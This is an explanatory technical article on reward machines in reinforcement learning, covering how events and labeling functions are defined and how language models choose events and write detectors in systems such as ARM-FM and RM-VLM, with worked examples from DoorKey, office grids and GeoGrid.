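# How language models choose and detect the events that drive reward machines

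## What are the events and the labeling function of a reward machine?

A reward machine is a small finite automaton that rewards a reinforcement learning agent when particular events occur in its environment, such as the agent picking up a key, a door opening, or a robot's gripper closing on an object. In early research on reward machines, human programmers chose the events that the automaton could use and built the detectors for them. Researchers now use language models for parts of this work.

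In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes the state $s$ of its environment and takes an action $a$. The environment then moves to a new state $s'$, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. Training changes the policy to raise the expected return, which is the sum of the rewards over time, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count less. The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, in which the reward for a step depends only on $s$, $a$ and $s'$. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent cannot perceive reward in the world by itself, so someone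 has to program the function that produces it.

### Rewards that depend on history

Many ordinary tasks fit the Markov assumption badly because their rewards depend on the history of the episode. Such rewards are called non-Markovian. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues) gives the example of opening a freezer door, taking something out and closing the door again. The reward is due only when the door is shut at the end, but a shut freezer door looks the same whether or not anyone has just opened it. A reward function based only on the latest step would give the same reward in both cases unless the state recorded what happened earlier.

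Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed the reward machine for such tasks in their 2018 paper. In their running example, an agent on an office grid must fetch coffee and bring it to an office without stepping on any decorations. If the environment state records only the agent's position, reaching the office should give a reward of 1 on some visits and 0 on others. The reward machine keeps track of whether the agent has reached the coffee. It starts in state $u_0$ and moves to $u_1$ when the agent gets there. Reaching the office gives a reward of 1 in $u_1$ and 0 in $u_0$. If the agent steps on a decoration, the machine moves to a state from which no reward can follow.

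### The formal definition

The definition has changed slightly since 2018. The version below comes from *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020), published in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in 2022.

It begins with a finite set $\mathcal{P}$ of propositions. A proposition is a yes-or-no statement about the environment at one time step, such as "the agent holds a key", and $\mathcal{P}$ as a whole is the machine's event vocabulary. The label at a time step, $\sigma$, is the set of propositions that hold at that step. With four propositions there are $2^4 = 16$ possible labels, including the empty one, and $2^{\mathcal{P}}$ stands for the set of them all. A simple reward machine is then a tuple $\langle U, u_0, F, \delta_u, \delta_r \rangle$:

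- $U$ is a finite set of machine states, and $u_0$ is the one in which every episode starts;
- $F$ is a set of terminal states, which may be empty if the task never ends;
- $\delta_u : U \times 2^{\mathcal{P}} \to U \cup F$ is the transition function, which takes the current machine state and the label and gives the next machine state;
- $\delta_r : U \times 2^{\mathcal{P}} \to \mathbb{R}$ is the reward function, which takes the same two inputs and gives a number.

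In the general form, $\delta_r$ returns a reward function over $s$, $a$ and $s'$ instead of a number. Toro Icarte and colleagues needed it for a simulated running robot, whose reward included a small penalty at every step for large forces on the joints. The simple form is enough for the examples here.

Writing out $\delta_u$ for every label is tedious, so researchers attach a logical formula to each transition instead. In the office task, the transition that completes the delivery has the formula "at the office and not on a decoration". From here on, "event" means a proposition or combination of propositions on which a transition depends.

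The labeling function, $L : S \times A \times S \to 2^{\mathcal{P}}$, connects the reward machine to the environment, where $S$ is the set of environment states and $A$ is the set of actions. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and arrives in $s'$, the labeling function produces the label $\sigma = L(s, a, s')$. If the machine is in state $u$, it then outputs the reward $\delta_r(u, \sigma)$ and moves to state $\delta_u(u, \sigma)$. A detector is the part of the labeling function that decides whether a single proposition holds; it can be a line of code, a trained classifier or a question to a model. The sequence of labels over an episode is the label trace. Labels are the only input to a simple reward machine, so two episodes with the same label trace receive the same rewards from it.

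The finite number of machine states also limits which rewards a reward machine can express. A machine with one state (in the general form) can express any Markovian reward function, and a machine with more states can handle sequences, loops, conditions and prohibitions. It cannot count without bound, because a finite automaton can distinguish only those histories that regular expressions can describe. For example, it cannot base the reward on how many times the agent has visited a location if that number has no upper limit.

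Papers differ in what the labeling function takes as input. In 2018 it took only the environment state. Camacho and colleagues added the action and the previous state, because some events, such as movement, are changes and are hard to recognize from a single state. *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) again uses only the state, which it receives as an image. Papers also differ in what the function returns. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) defines a labeling function that returns one event symbol, while the others return a set of propositions. This difference matters when two propositions hold at the same time.

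### An example: the DoorKey machine

DoorKey is a task from MiniGrid, a suite of small grid worlds. The agent must find a key, unlock a door with it and walk to a green goal square. The environment itself pays only at the goal, which makes the task hard to learn by random exploration. Creus Castanver and colleagues had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI that also accepts images, generate a reward machine for the task, and they print the result in their appendix:

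| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ | `has_key` | $u_1$ | 0.2 |
| $u_1$ | `not_has_key` | $u_0$ | −0.2 |
| $u_1$ | `is_door_in_env_open` | $u_2$ | 0.3 |
| $u_2$ | `at_goal` | $u_3$ | 1.0 |

In every other case, the machine stays in its current state and gives a reward of 0. In state $u_0$, the agent still needs the key; in $u_1$, it has the key and needs to open the door; in $u_2$, the door is open; and in $u_3$, the task is done.

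Suppose the agent picks up the key, drops it, picks it up again and then finishes the task. Here is the episode, with most of the walking left out and each label written as a set.

| Step | What happens | Label | Machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent walks towards the key | {`not_has_key`} | $u_0 \to u_0$ | 0 |
| 2 | Agent picks up the key | {`has_key`} | $u_0 \to u_1$ | 0.2 |
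| 3 | Agent drops the key | {`not_has_key`} | $u_1 \to u_0$ | −0.2 |
| 4 | Agent picks up the key again | {`has_key`} | $u_0 \to u_1$ | 0.2 |
| 5 | Agent walks to the door | {`has_key`} | $u_1 \to u_1$ | 0 |
| 6 | Agent opens the door | {`has_key`, `is_door_in_env_open`} | $u_1 \to u_2$ | 0.3 |
| 7 | Agent walks through | {`has_key`, `is_door_in_env_open`} | $u_2 \to u_2$ | 0 |
| 8 | Agent reaches the goal | {`has_key`, `is_door_in_env_open`, `at_goal`} | $u_2 \to u_3$ | 1.0 |

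The rewards add up to 1.5 before discounting. An agent that never dropped the key would also receive 1.5, since the penalty in step 3 cancels the second reward for the key. The learner receives more than the table shows, because ARM-FM adds the machine's reward to the environment's reward for reaching the goal. Creus Castanver and colleagues state in their DoorKey prompt that this reward is 1, which would bring the total for this episode to 2.5.

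Steps 1 and 3 have the same label, but only step 3 incurs a penalty. The detector for `not_has_key` checks whether the agent currently lacks a key, so it returns true from the start of the episode, before the agent has picked one up. The machine state distinguishes losing the key from not having picked it up yet, because the agent had the key a moment earlier in $u_1$ but not in $u_0$. An agent that drops the key in $u_2$, after the door opens, receives no penalty, which is sensible because it no longer needs the key.

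At step 6, two detectors return true, so a labeling function that returns a set can report both events, while one that returns a single symbol must omit one. The omission is harmless here provided the function returns the open door, because no transition out of $u_1$ depends on `has_key`. A conflict would arise if the door were open and the agent's hands were empty while the machine was in $u_1$, since the two events lead to different machine states and the printed machine has no explicit rule for choosing between them. DoorKey never produces that combination, because dropping a key and opening a door are separate actions and the machine leaves $u_1$ as soon as the door opens. In an environment where several things can change in one step, the machine's designer would have to rank the events or write formulas that exclude each other, such as "no key and door closed".

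DoorKey also depends only mildly on history. Its full environment state records what the agent is carrying and whether the door is locked, so a programmer could read most of the agent's progress directly from the state. In this task, the machine mainly adds rewards for intermediate steps. In the office example, where the state is only the agent's position, the machine's memory is necessary.

### Why the policy receives the machine state

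When the office agent is in a corridor with the coffee to its left and the office to its right, the correct move depends on whether it has already fetched the coffee. Its position does not contain that information, so a policy that receives only $s$ must act the same way in both situations and will be wrong in one of them. Toro Icarte and colleagues give the policy the machine state as a second input, $\pi(a \mid s, u)$. They show that the pairs $\langle s, u \rangle$ form the states of an ordinary Markov decision process with Markovian rewards, so standard learning algorithms apply and keep any guarantee of converging to an optimal policy.

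Creus Castanver and colleagues do this with text. The language model writes a short instruction for each machine state, a second step converts the instruction into a vector of numbers (an embedding), and the policy receives that vector together with the observation. They also trained a single agent on up to ten tasks at once in XLand-MiniGrid, a larger family of grid worlds, and compared versions with and without the embeddings and the machine's rewards. The agent with rewards but no embeddings learned something but struggled as tasks were added, and the agent with embeddings but no machine rewards degraded quickly. Only the agent with both kept a high success rate at ten tasks. This is good evidence that the embedding matters, but it doesn't isolate the value of the agent knowing its progress through a task, because the embedding also carries information about which task it should be doing.

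Labels determine the agent's rewards during training. They also determine the machine state, which the policy receives as part of its input at every step, so the policy needs a working labeling function even after training ends. If a faulty detector reported a key that the agent did not hold, the DoorKey machine would give a reward of 0.2 and move to $u_1$, and a trained policy would head for the door without the key.

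Some learning methods depend even more on labels. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe one that uses the label of each real step to compute the reward and next machine state that would have followed from every other machine state. An agent that enters the office before it has coffee can therefore learn how to reach the office, which it will need to do later. The method outperformed the plain approach in all their experiments. However, one wrong label can corrupt the updates for several machine states at once. This risk did not arise in their experiments because the labels were correct by construction.

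### Who supplies the events and the detectors

For most of the history of reward machines, a person chose the events and wrote the labeling function anew for each environment. Camacho and colleagues explicitly assume that the programmer selects the vocabulary and, where necessary, constructs the labeling function. The work this takes depends on the environment. Sometimes the propositions are already among a simulator's variables, as in DoorKey, where a detector can look up what the agent is carrying. When the state consists of pixels, someone has to build a detector that extracts the proposition from the image.

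Toro Icarte and colleagues remarked in 2018 that once the relevant events exist, creating a new machine is straightforward. For example, the eight propositions they chose for their office grid (coffee, mail, office, decoration and four marked locations) were enough for four different tasks. Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019) found the machine itself a burden, and in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* they wrote an algorithm that infers it from experience. The algorithm keeps a hypothesis about the machine, collects episodes whose rewards contradict it, and then searches for the smallest machine consistent with those episodes. But it still needed the propositions and the labeling function in advance. In their driving example, the car has to stop at intersections only when it is on an ordinary road, and they assume that it senses correctly which kind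 of road it is on.

Choosing the events, writing the transitions between machine states, and building the detectors are separate jobs, and a language model may take over any of them.

| | Chooses the events | Writes the transitions | Builds the detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toro Icarte and colleagues (2018) | Programmer | Programmer | Programmer |
| Xu and colleagues | Programmer | Inference algorithm, from episodes | Programmer |
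| Creus Castanver and colleagues | Language model | Language model | Language model, as Python code |
| Parac and Ardon | Language model | Language model | Vision-language model, from images |

The two recent systems choose events at different stages. In ARM-FM, the language model chooses them while it writes the machine for one task, and a later prompt asks for a Python function to match each event name. For DoorKey, a person checked the result after three rounds of automatic revision and found nothing to correct. In RM-VLM, the language model proposes one set of propositions for a whole collection of tasks, then uses that set to write a machine for each task. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, then decides which propositions hold in each image.

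## How do language models choose the events?

Researchers give language models different amounts of freedom to choose events. In LARL-RM, a person fixes the event vocabulary in advance, and the model can only arrange those events into an automaton. In ARM-FM, the model invents new events for each task, and in RM-VLM it derives one vocabulary from the descriptions of all the tasks in an environment. The vocabulary matters because a reward machine cannot react to anything outside it, however well the model writes the transitions.

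### Events fixed in advance

*Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning* (Meshkat Alsadat, Gaglione and colleagues, 2024) tested LARL-RM on a simulated car that has to drive to intersection $J$, turn right and continue to intersection $b$. The vocabulary has five propositions: the car is at $J$, the car is at $b$, the light is green ($g$), another car is in the way ($c$), and a pedestrian is in the way ($p$).

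They obtained the automaton from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early OpenAI chat model, with a series of prompts. They first told the model that it was an expert in American traffic rules and asked for the steps to make a right turn. The model answered in ordinary prose. They then gave it those steps and a list of the permitted propositions and actions, and told it to map the steps onto the list. In the final prompt, they asked it to work out states and transitions from the mapped steps.

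The mapping loses much of the model's knowledge about driving. The model's printed answer lists getting into the rightmost lane and signaling right before checking for traffic and pedestrians. The vocabulary includes other cars and pedestrians but not lanes or turn signals, so the first two steps cannot affect any transition.

The automaton in LARL-RM sorts label traces into those that might earn a positive reward and those that should not. A separate algorithm infers the reward machine from the car's experience and uses this advice to search through fewer candidates. If the car earns a positive reward on a trace that the automaton had ruled out, the algorithm adds the trace to the prompt and the model writes a new automaton. In the second case study, the model had required the car to pass through $J$ on its way to $b$, but the true reward depended only on reaching $b$ with a green light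 and a clear road. The model dropped $J$ after receiving a counterexample. Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues report that the advice sped up convergence by 30% in their two case studies.

The repair can change only the automaton's transitions. A counterexample is a sequence of labels, and labels consist of the propositions that someone chose at the start, so no counterexample could reveal that the vocabulary lacks a turn signal. The convergence proof also assumes that a reward machine over those propositions can express the true rewards. Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues describe another prompt that needs no list of propositions, only a task description and some example automata. They don't explain how they would match the symbols the language model invents with the labels the environment produces, which the algorithm would need to compare the automaton with the car's experience.

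### Events invented for each task

Creus Castanver and colleagues do not give the language model a fixed vocabulary of events. They print the full prompts for DoorKey. A generator model writes the reward machine, and a critic model reviews it.

The generator's prompt starts with a short description of the environment: the agent is a colored triangle, a key unlocks a door of the same color, and the episode ends at the goal or at the step limit. Then comes the mission in a single sentence. The instructions that follow shape the events in several ways:

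- The machine must make the reward denser, so the model needs events for intermediate progress as well as for the goal.
- Each event must be a Boolean function of the environment state and not a raw action.
- The machine must have as few states and transitions as possible. Anything irrelevant goes into a single `else` transition that leaves the machine where it is.
- Each event name must be clear and must be a valid name for a Python function.

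The rule against using raw actions as events prevents the machine from rewarding failed attempts. An agent in MiniGrid can perform the `pickup` action while facing an empty square, but `has_key` is true only if the pickup succeeded.

The rule about names is there for the later prompt that requests the matching Python functions. That prompt contains the finished machine but no definitions of the events, so the model writing the functions has to infer what each event means from its name and its place in the machine.

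The output format allows only one event name per transition and no logical formulas, so negations and combinations need their own names. DoorKey has both `has_key` and `not_has_key`, and the machine for KeyCorridor, in which the agent searches side rooms for a hidden key, has an event called `on_purple_door_and_not_has_key`. The names also vary between tasks. Not carrying the key is called `not_has_key` in DoorKey, `no_key` in BlockedUnlockPickup and, for a yellow key, `lost_y_key` in UnlockToUnlock. Each machine is usable by itself, but the method does not encourage the model to reuse an event or its detector in the next task.

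The critic then checks the machine against a list. It looks for unnecessary states and for events that are really actions. It checks that every possible change in the key predicates either has its own transition or falls under `else`, and it must identify missing edge cases. It also checks whether progress earns a reward, whether setbacks carry a suitable penalty and whether the agent could exploit the amounts. It confirms that the sequence of states enforces the mission and that the format is right. The critic must cite specific transitions, list concrete changes and end with a verdict on whether the machine needs any. The generator then revises the machine, and the loop repeats for a set number of rounds.

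Two of the critic's requirements on this list are in tension, since the machine should be small but also cover every relevant change. An omitted event falls under `else`, so a machine can ignore something important and still formally satisfy the coverage rule. The critic has to identify the omission as important, and a person sometimes had to step in, as when the machine for UnlockPickup ignored the agent dropping its key.

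The printed machines also suggest that the review can miss simpler errors. The machine for Craftium, a Minecraft-like 3D world, has a transition to a state $u_4$ that is missing from its list of states, and it assigns the rewards for stone, iron and diamond to transitions that are not in the machine. This may be a misprint, because Creus Castanver and colleagues report that the agent learned the whole task.

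*LANTERN* (Alinejad, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a system for transferring knowledge between tasks, prompts a language model to extract the subgoals and their order from a task description, and then to define the automaton's states and transitions and briefly describe each state. It has no separate step for choosing events, and the event symbols are the names on the transitions. In one example, the agent must collect a key and a shield, open a chest for a sword and defeat a dragon, so the symbols are `key`, `shield`, `sword` and `dragon`. A labeling function connects these symbols to observable conditions such as collecting an item, but Alinejad and colleagues don't specify who writes it. Their experiments provide little evidence about the quality of the events, since the baseline without transfer also uses an automaton from a language model.

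### Choosing events without knowing what the detectors can read

In ARM-FM, the prompt for writing detectors lists what the code may read: the object in any grid cell, the agent's position and direction, what the agent is carrying, the size of the grid, and whether a door is open or locked. The generator and critic prompts printed for DoorKey do not include this list. The model therefore names the events before it has any information about what the code can measure.

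This does no harm in DoorKey, because the obvious events all correspond to something on the list. In a less familiar environment, the model could easily choose an event that the code cannot detect. If it proposed `has_visited_left_room`, for example, no function could return the right answer in every case, because the list covers only the present state of the grid and each detector receives only that state.

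The process also has no good way to correct a badly chosen event. Creus Castanver and colleagues require a function named after every event. The critic that reviews these functions can request changes to the code but isn't instructed to send an event back, so a function is likely to have the right name but test something else. This seems to happen in UnlockToUnlock. Its machine has an event called `entered_goal_room`, but the attributes listed for DoorKey include nothing about rooms. The printed function checks whether the agent is in the leftmost five columns, a test labeled an "example check" in a code comment. The event means what its name suggests only if the goal room occupies those columns.

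Giving the generator the list would reduce this risk, though it might lead the model to choose whatever is easiest to read. Another remedy is to let the detector-writing step reject an event and return it to the generator with a reason.

### One vocabulary for a family of tasks

Parac and Ardon reverse the order. Their first prompt contains a description of the scene and all the tasks for that environment, and the model returns only a list of propositions, each with a short symbol and a description. A second prompt, used once per task, contains this list and requests the machine. Their rules for events and machines differ from those of ARM-FM in almost every respect:

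| | ARM-FM | RM-VLM |
|---|---|---|
| When the model chooses events | While writing each machine | Before writing any machine |
| What defines an event | A function name | A symbol and a description |
| Negations | Separate events | Not allowed as separate propositions; formulas express them |
| Intermediate steps | Encouraged, to make rewards denser | Left out of the vocabulary unless a task refers to them |
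| Size of the machine | As few states as possible | As many meaningful intermediate states as possible |

Parac and Ardon also forbid propositions that count things, because the reward machine is supposed to track progress. They tell the language model to distinguish exactly the objects and attributes that the tasks distinguish. If one task mentions red triangles and another mentions blue objects of any shape, the vocabulary has to distinguish both colors and shapes.

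The main practical benefit is that a vision-language model needs to label a set of images only once. The same labels then serve every task, whereas new events in ARM-FM require new detectors. But if a later task needs a new distinction, the vocabulary would have to grow and the images would need labels for it.

Sharing a vocabulary across tasks can also supply propositions that these rules would exclude if the model considered one task alone. In the first prompt, Parac and Ardon forbid propositions for mere preconditions, but in the second they tell the model to give each necessary precondition its own transition. In OGBench-Scene, one of their environments, a simulated robot arm must unlock a drawer or window before opening it. One task is to open both, and its description does not mention locks. A model that followed the rules for this task alone would have no proposition for unlocking,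 so it could not express the transition required by the second prompt. Another task in the set is to close the drawer and window and lock them again, which adds the locks to the shared vocabulary and lets the machine for the opening task use them. The vocabulary for one task therefore depends on which other tasks are in the set.

### How well the generated vocabularies did

Parac and Ardon tested both steps with Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model from Google, on four tasks in each of three environments: OGBench-Scene; GeoGrid, a grid world with colored circles and triangles; and MiniWorld-Pickup, a 3D room with colored boxes and balls. They ran the generation ten times per task and compared the results with reference propositions and machines written by experts.

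A generated vocabulary can differ from the reference and still be adequate. For GeoGrid, the experts used three colors and two shapes, while the model generated six propositions, one for each object. The two sets can express the same things, because "red" means "red circle or red triangle" and "red circle" means "red and circle". To handle such differences, Parac and Ardon had the same language model translate each generated proposition into a formula over the reference ones. By this measure, every run captured all the reference propositions the tasks required.

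For the machines, they compared the shortest label sequences that complete the task, up to a length of 15, and counted two machines as equivalent if these sequences were the same. They also tried two prompts. With the decomposed prompt, the model writes a small machine for each independent subgoal and a program combines them. With the monolithic prompt, the model writes a single machine for the whole task. These are the numbers of runs that produced an equivalent machine:

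| Task | Reference propositions, decomposed | Reference propositions, monolithic | Generated propositions, decomposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OGBench-Scene: open drawer and window | 10/10 | 0/10 | 8/10 |
| OGBench-Scene: close and lock both | 10/10 | 0/10 | 10/10 |
| OGBench-Scene: cube in drawer, window open | 10/10 | 0/10 | 10/10 |
| MiniWorld-Pickup: all six objects, in color order | 10/10 | 8/10 | 7/10 |
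| MiniWorld-Pickup: three balls in order, never a box | 10/10 | 9/10 | 10/10 |
| MiniWorld-Pickup: ball, box, another ball | 10/10 | 10/10 | 9/10 |
| The other six tasks together | 60/60 | 60/60 | 60/60 |
| Total | 120/120 | 87/120 | 114/120 |

The six failures with generated propositions were malformed machines. Some were non-deterministic, meaning that two transitions out of the same state could apply to the same label. How the model had to write the machine mattered more than who chose the events. Even with the experts' propositions, the monolithic prompt failed 33 times, mostly on tasks with several valid orders. For example, if the robot can open either the drawer or the window first, a single machine needs a separate path for each order.

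The same model proposed the propositions and translated them for the comparison, so an error in its translation could have hidden a missing event. The machine test partly guards against this because it uses the same translations to compare the label sequences. A wrong translation would usually have made a correct machine look wrong, which can have happened in at most six runs.

It is harder to tell whether the model proposed more events than it needed. Parac and Ardon report that all but one of the 173 generated propositions appeared in at least one of the machines generated afterwards. The model therefore used nearly all of them, but a smaller vocabulary might have worked as well, and there is no count of superfluous propositions. The total is too small for there to be many. If each of the ten runs produced one vocabulary per environment, the 30 vocabularies averaged about 5.8 propositions,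 compared with five in each of the experts' vocabularies.

The model also had considerable help from its prompts. The machine prompt contains a list of physical constraints for each environment, and some of these are advice on writing the machine. For MiniWorld-Pickup, the list includes an instruction to add a rejecting transition for every pickup that breaks a strict order. For both GeoGrid and MiniWorld-Pickup, the list uses symbols from the experts' vocabulary, such as `r&c` for a red circle. One of the general instructions gives "never pick up X" as an example of a constraint, which closely matches a MiniWorld-Pickup task. The prompts may work less well on environments that Parac and Ardon did not have in mind when writing them.

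Finally, they trained all their agents with the experts' propositions and machines. The agents' success rates therefore show what an agent can learn with a good vocabulary, but not how it would do with one from the model.

Creus Castanver and colleagues tested generation on more tasks but with a looser measure. They had open-weight models of various sizes write machines, detectors and instructions for 1,000 XLand-MiniGrid tasks, and used another language model to judge whether the results were correct. Larger models did better. The judge scored the machines and the code but did not score the choice of events separately, so a machine with sound transitions and poorly chosen events might have passed.

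### Where the events come from

In most of these tests, the task description already names the events. A GeoGrid description, for example, lists a red, a green and a blue triangle for the agent to visit in that order, and the model mainly has to decide whether to treat color and shape separately. XLand-MiniGrid builds its tasks from a fixed set of 14 kinds of goal, such as holding an object or standing next to it, and 11 kinds of rule for how objects change, so its task descriptions also leave the model little to invent.

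Craftium is a better test of whether a language model can invent events. The environment rewards only getting a diamond, but the reward machine has events for getting wood, stone, iron and diamond, in that order. Creus Castanver and colleagues attribute these events to the model's existing knowledge of Minecraft-like games and report that no person intervened. Minecraft is among the most thoroughly documented games, so this success may not carry over to an environment that the model's training data doesn't cover. In KeyCorridor, where the useful intermediate steps are less obvious, a person had to suggest some.

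The events may also come from the simulator. For Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the printed machine uses `near_object`, `grasp_success`, `object_near_goal` and `success`, along with negations of the first three. These names look more like a simulator's status variables than phrases from a task such as "pick a puck and place it on a shelf". The agent observes only positions, orientations and how far the gripper is open, so code for `grasp_success` would have to either work out from these numbers whether the robot holds the object or read a value the simulator had already computed.

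Creus Castanver and colleagues print neither the Meta-World prompts nor the detectors, so their paper doesn't show whether the model invented these events or found them in a description of the simulator's interface. The model deserves less credit if it found them. If the simulator already had a variable for a successful grasp, a programmer had decided that grasping was worth tracking and had set the threshold, and the model only selected the variable. The final event, `success`, probably came from the simulator, which needs its own test of success to give the sparse reward at the end of the task.

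## When is a set of events too coarse or too fine?

A labeling function discards most of the environment state on purpose. For example, most of the office grid's 108 positions produce the same empty label. A vocabulary is too coarse if the labels also discard something the reward depends on. A vocabulary that is too fine doesn't make the reward harder to express, but each proposition needs a detector that can fail, and a machine with many intermediate events can end up accepting only one way of doing the task.

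### The sufficiency condition

Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, state the minimum that the labels must achieve: the label trace has to determine the reward and whether the episode has ended. For a simple reward machine, which has no other input, the condition on rewards is

$$\lambda(h) = \lambda(h') \;\Rightarrow\; r(h) = r(h')$$

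for any two histories $h$ and $h'$ that can occur in the environment. Here $\lambda(h)$ is the label trace of a history and $r(h)$ is the reward it deserves at its last step.

The condition is necessary because a reward machine gives the same reward to any two histories with the same trace, even if they should get different rewards. The machine starts in $u_0$ both times, and because the labels match at every step, $\delta_u$ gives the same next state each time. At the end, the machine is in the same state $u$ with the same label $\sigma$, so it outputs the same reward, $\delta_r(u, \sigma)$. If the correct rewards are 1 and 0, any single output is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the histories. Adding states or improving the transitions would not help, because the argument holds for every machine over that vocabulary.

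In an example from Parac and colleagues, two traces that deserve different rewards become identical if the coffee proposition is missing. One agent in the office grid starts at position (4, 6), steps left to the coffee machine, steps back, and moves down twice to the office. It deserves a reward of 1. A second agent starts in the same place and moves down, up, down and down again. It reaches the office in the same number of steps but without coffee, so it deserves 0. The coffee proposition makes the traces differ at the second label. Without it, both consist of four empty labels followed by {`office`}.

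Parac and colleagues also allow the reward to depend on the current environment state, which makes the condition easier to meet. This change would not help here because both agents finish in the same position.

When the condition holds, some function of the trace gives the right rewards. A finite machine can compute that function unless it requires something like counting without limit.

### Two doors and one proposition

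One of ARM-FM's DoorKey detectors, `is_door_in_env_open`, scans the whole grid and returns true if it finds any open door. This coarse proposition works in DoorKey, which has only one door, but it could fail in an environment with several doors, where the open door might be the wrong one.

Suppose a room has a locked red door that leads to the goal and an unlocked blue door that leads to an empty closet. The designer wants to give a reward of 0.3 for opening the red door and nothing for opening the blue one.

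| Step | First episode | Second episode | Label in both episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent picks up the key | Agent picks up the key | {`has_key`} |
| 2 | Agent opens the red door | Agent opens the blue door | {`has_key`, `is_door_in_env_open`} |
| Reward deserved at step 2 | 0.3 | 0 | |

The traces are identical, so no machine over these propositions can reward both episodes correctly. The DoorKey machine would give a reward of 0.3 in both and move to $u_2$, where its instruction is to go to the goal. In the second episode, the red door is still locked, and the agent could now drop the key without a penalty. If the agent opened the blue door, left it open, and then picked up the key, the machine would give the 0.3 reward on the step after the pickup, whatever the agent did on that step.

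Replacing the proposition with `red_door_open` solves the problem. A separate proposition for the blue door is unnecessary because no reward depends on it.

Whether a vocabulary is sufficient depends on the rewards it has to support. If the designer wanted to reward only reaching the goal, `at_goal` would be enough and the coarse door proposition would not matter. The same vocabulary may still be too coarse for intermediate rewards.

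A transition's formula can be too coarse even when the vocabulary is fine enough. GeoGrid has a red circle and a red triangle, and one task requires the agent to visit both. If two successive transitions each had the formula "red", the agent could satisfy both by standing on the red circle twice. Parac and Ardon warn the language model about this in their prompts and tell it to use "red and circle" when the machine must track the two objects separately. They give the same warning for MiniWorld-Pickup, but objects there disappear when the agent picks them up. A machine that only had to check that the agent had collected both red objects could therefore safely use "red" twice, because the second red object must be the other one.

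### Sufficient events that give too little guidance

A vocabulary can meet the sufficiency condition and still leave the agent with almost nothing to learn from. In KeyCorridor, the agent has to find a key in a side room and use it to unlock another door. A machine that gives a reward only at the end is correct, but an agent exploring at random will rarely receive that reward. Suppose it has a 1% chance of entering the right room, then a 1% chance of taking the key, and then a 1% chance of unlocking the door. It would complete all three steps in one episode out of a million, but it would receive a reward for entering the room in one out of a hundred.

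According to Creus Castanyer and colleagues, the first machine that the language model generated for KeyCorridor was too sparse. A person advised the model to define intermediate rewards and suggested crossing doors or entering new rooms as signs of progress. The model then wrote the machine that they print in their appendix:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
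| $u_0$ | `on_purple_door_and_not_has_key` | $u_1$ | 0.1 |
| $u_1$ | `got_key` | $u_2$ | 0.2 |
| $u_2$ | `on_purple_door_and_has_key` | $u_3$ | 0.25 |
| $u_2$ | `opened_red_door` | $u_4$ | 0.5 |
| $u_3$ | `opened_red_door` | $u_4$ | 0.5 |

Both purple-door events follow the person's suggestion. They don't change what the environment ultimately rewards, but they give the agent intermediate goals.

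The correction to UnlockPickup, where the agent has to unlock a door and pick up an object behind it, addressed a different fault. The first machine had no transition for dropping the key, so it stayed in the state for an agent with a key even after the agent dropped it. The policy would then receive the instruction for the next stage without having the key. A person pointed out the omission, and the model added the event `lost_y_key`, which returns the machine to $u_0$ with a reward of −0.1. As in DoorKey, this penalty cancels the reward for picking up the key.

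The original reward machine for UnlockPickup probably had enough information to detect that the agent had dropped the key. If it had a proposition for holding the key, that proposition would have disappeared from the label at that point. The model needed a new event name only because ARM-FM has no formulas for negation.

Creus Castanyer and colleagues report that the agents learned both tasks after the corrections, but they give no results for the original machines, so it is unclear how much either fault would have slowed learning. They also corrected the Meta-World machine, with which agents had grasped the object but then failed to move it. The person who corrected it judged the events adequate and changed only the sizes of the rewards, so an agent that stops making progress does not always need a finer set of events.

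Reward shaping can also guide an agent without adding new events. On GeoGrid, Parac and Ardon compared two agents whose machines used the same propositions. Both received the machine's sparse reward, but one also received potential-based shaping, which rewarded it for moving to machine states closer to completion. The agent with shaping learned faster. But as Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, shaping based on the machine state gives no signal until a proposition changes. In robotics, an agent acting at random may see the same label almost everywhere it goes. Li and colleagues therefore use labeled examples to learn how close the agent is to making each proposition true, and they reward the agent for getting closer.

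### What extra propositions cost

If the labeling function returns a set of propositions, adding a proposition cannot break the sufficiency condition, because two histories with different traces will still have different traces. In ARM-FM's formal definition, however, the labeling function returns a single symbol, so a new event could displace an old one.

The first problem with adding propositions is that each one doubles the number of possible labels. Five propositions allow $2^5 = 32$ labels and twelve allow 4,096. RM-VLM stores a probability for every pair of machine states and every possible label, so a machine with five states needs $25 \times 32 = 800$ entries with five propositions and 102,400 with twelve. Most of these labels may never occur. In GeoGrid, the agent is either on an empty cell or on one of six objects, so only seven of the 32 labels can occur.

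A large number of labels may not slow learning much. Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret*, studied machines whose transitions are random and initially unknown to the learner. They proved an upper bound on regret, the reward that the learner loses compared with an optimal policy. For one version of their algorithm, the bound grows as

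$$D^{\times}\sqrt{(Q^2E + O^2A)\,T}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. $Q$ is the number of machine states, $E$ is the largest number of labels relevant to any one of them, $O$ and $A$ are the numbers of environment states and actions, and $T$ is the number of steps. $D^{\times}$ measures how long it can take to get from one combination of environment state and machine state to another.

For an office grid with 108 positions, four actions and a machine with five states, $O^2A$ is 46,656. With eight relevant labels, $Q^2E$ is only 200. If all 256 labels over eight propositions were relevant, $Q^2E$ would be 6,400, and the whole bound would rise by about 6% if $D^{\times}$ stayed the same. An upper bound does not predict how fast a particular agent will learn, and Bourel and colleagues assume correct labels. But in a case like this, the size of the environment matters much more than the number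 of labels.

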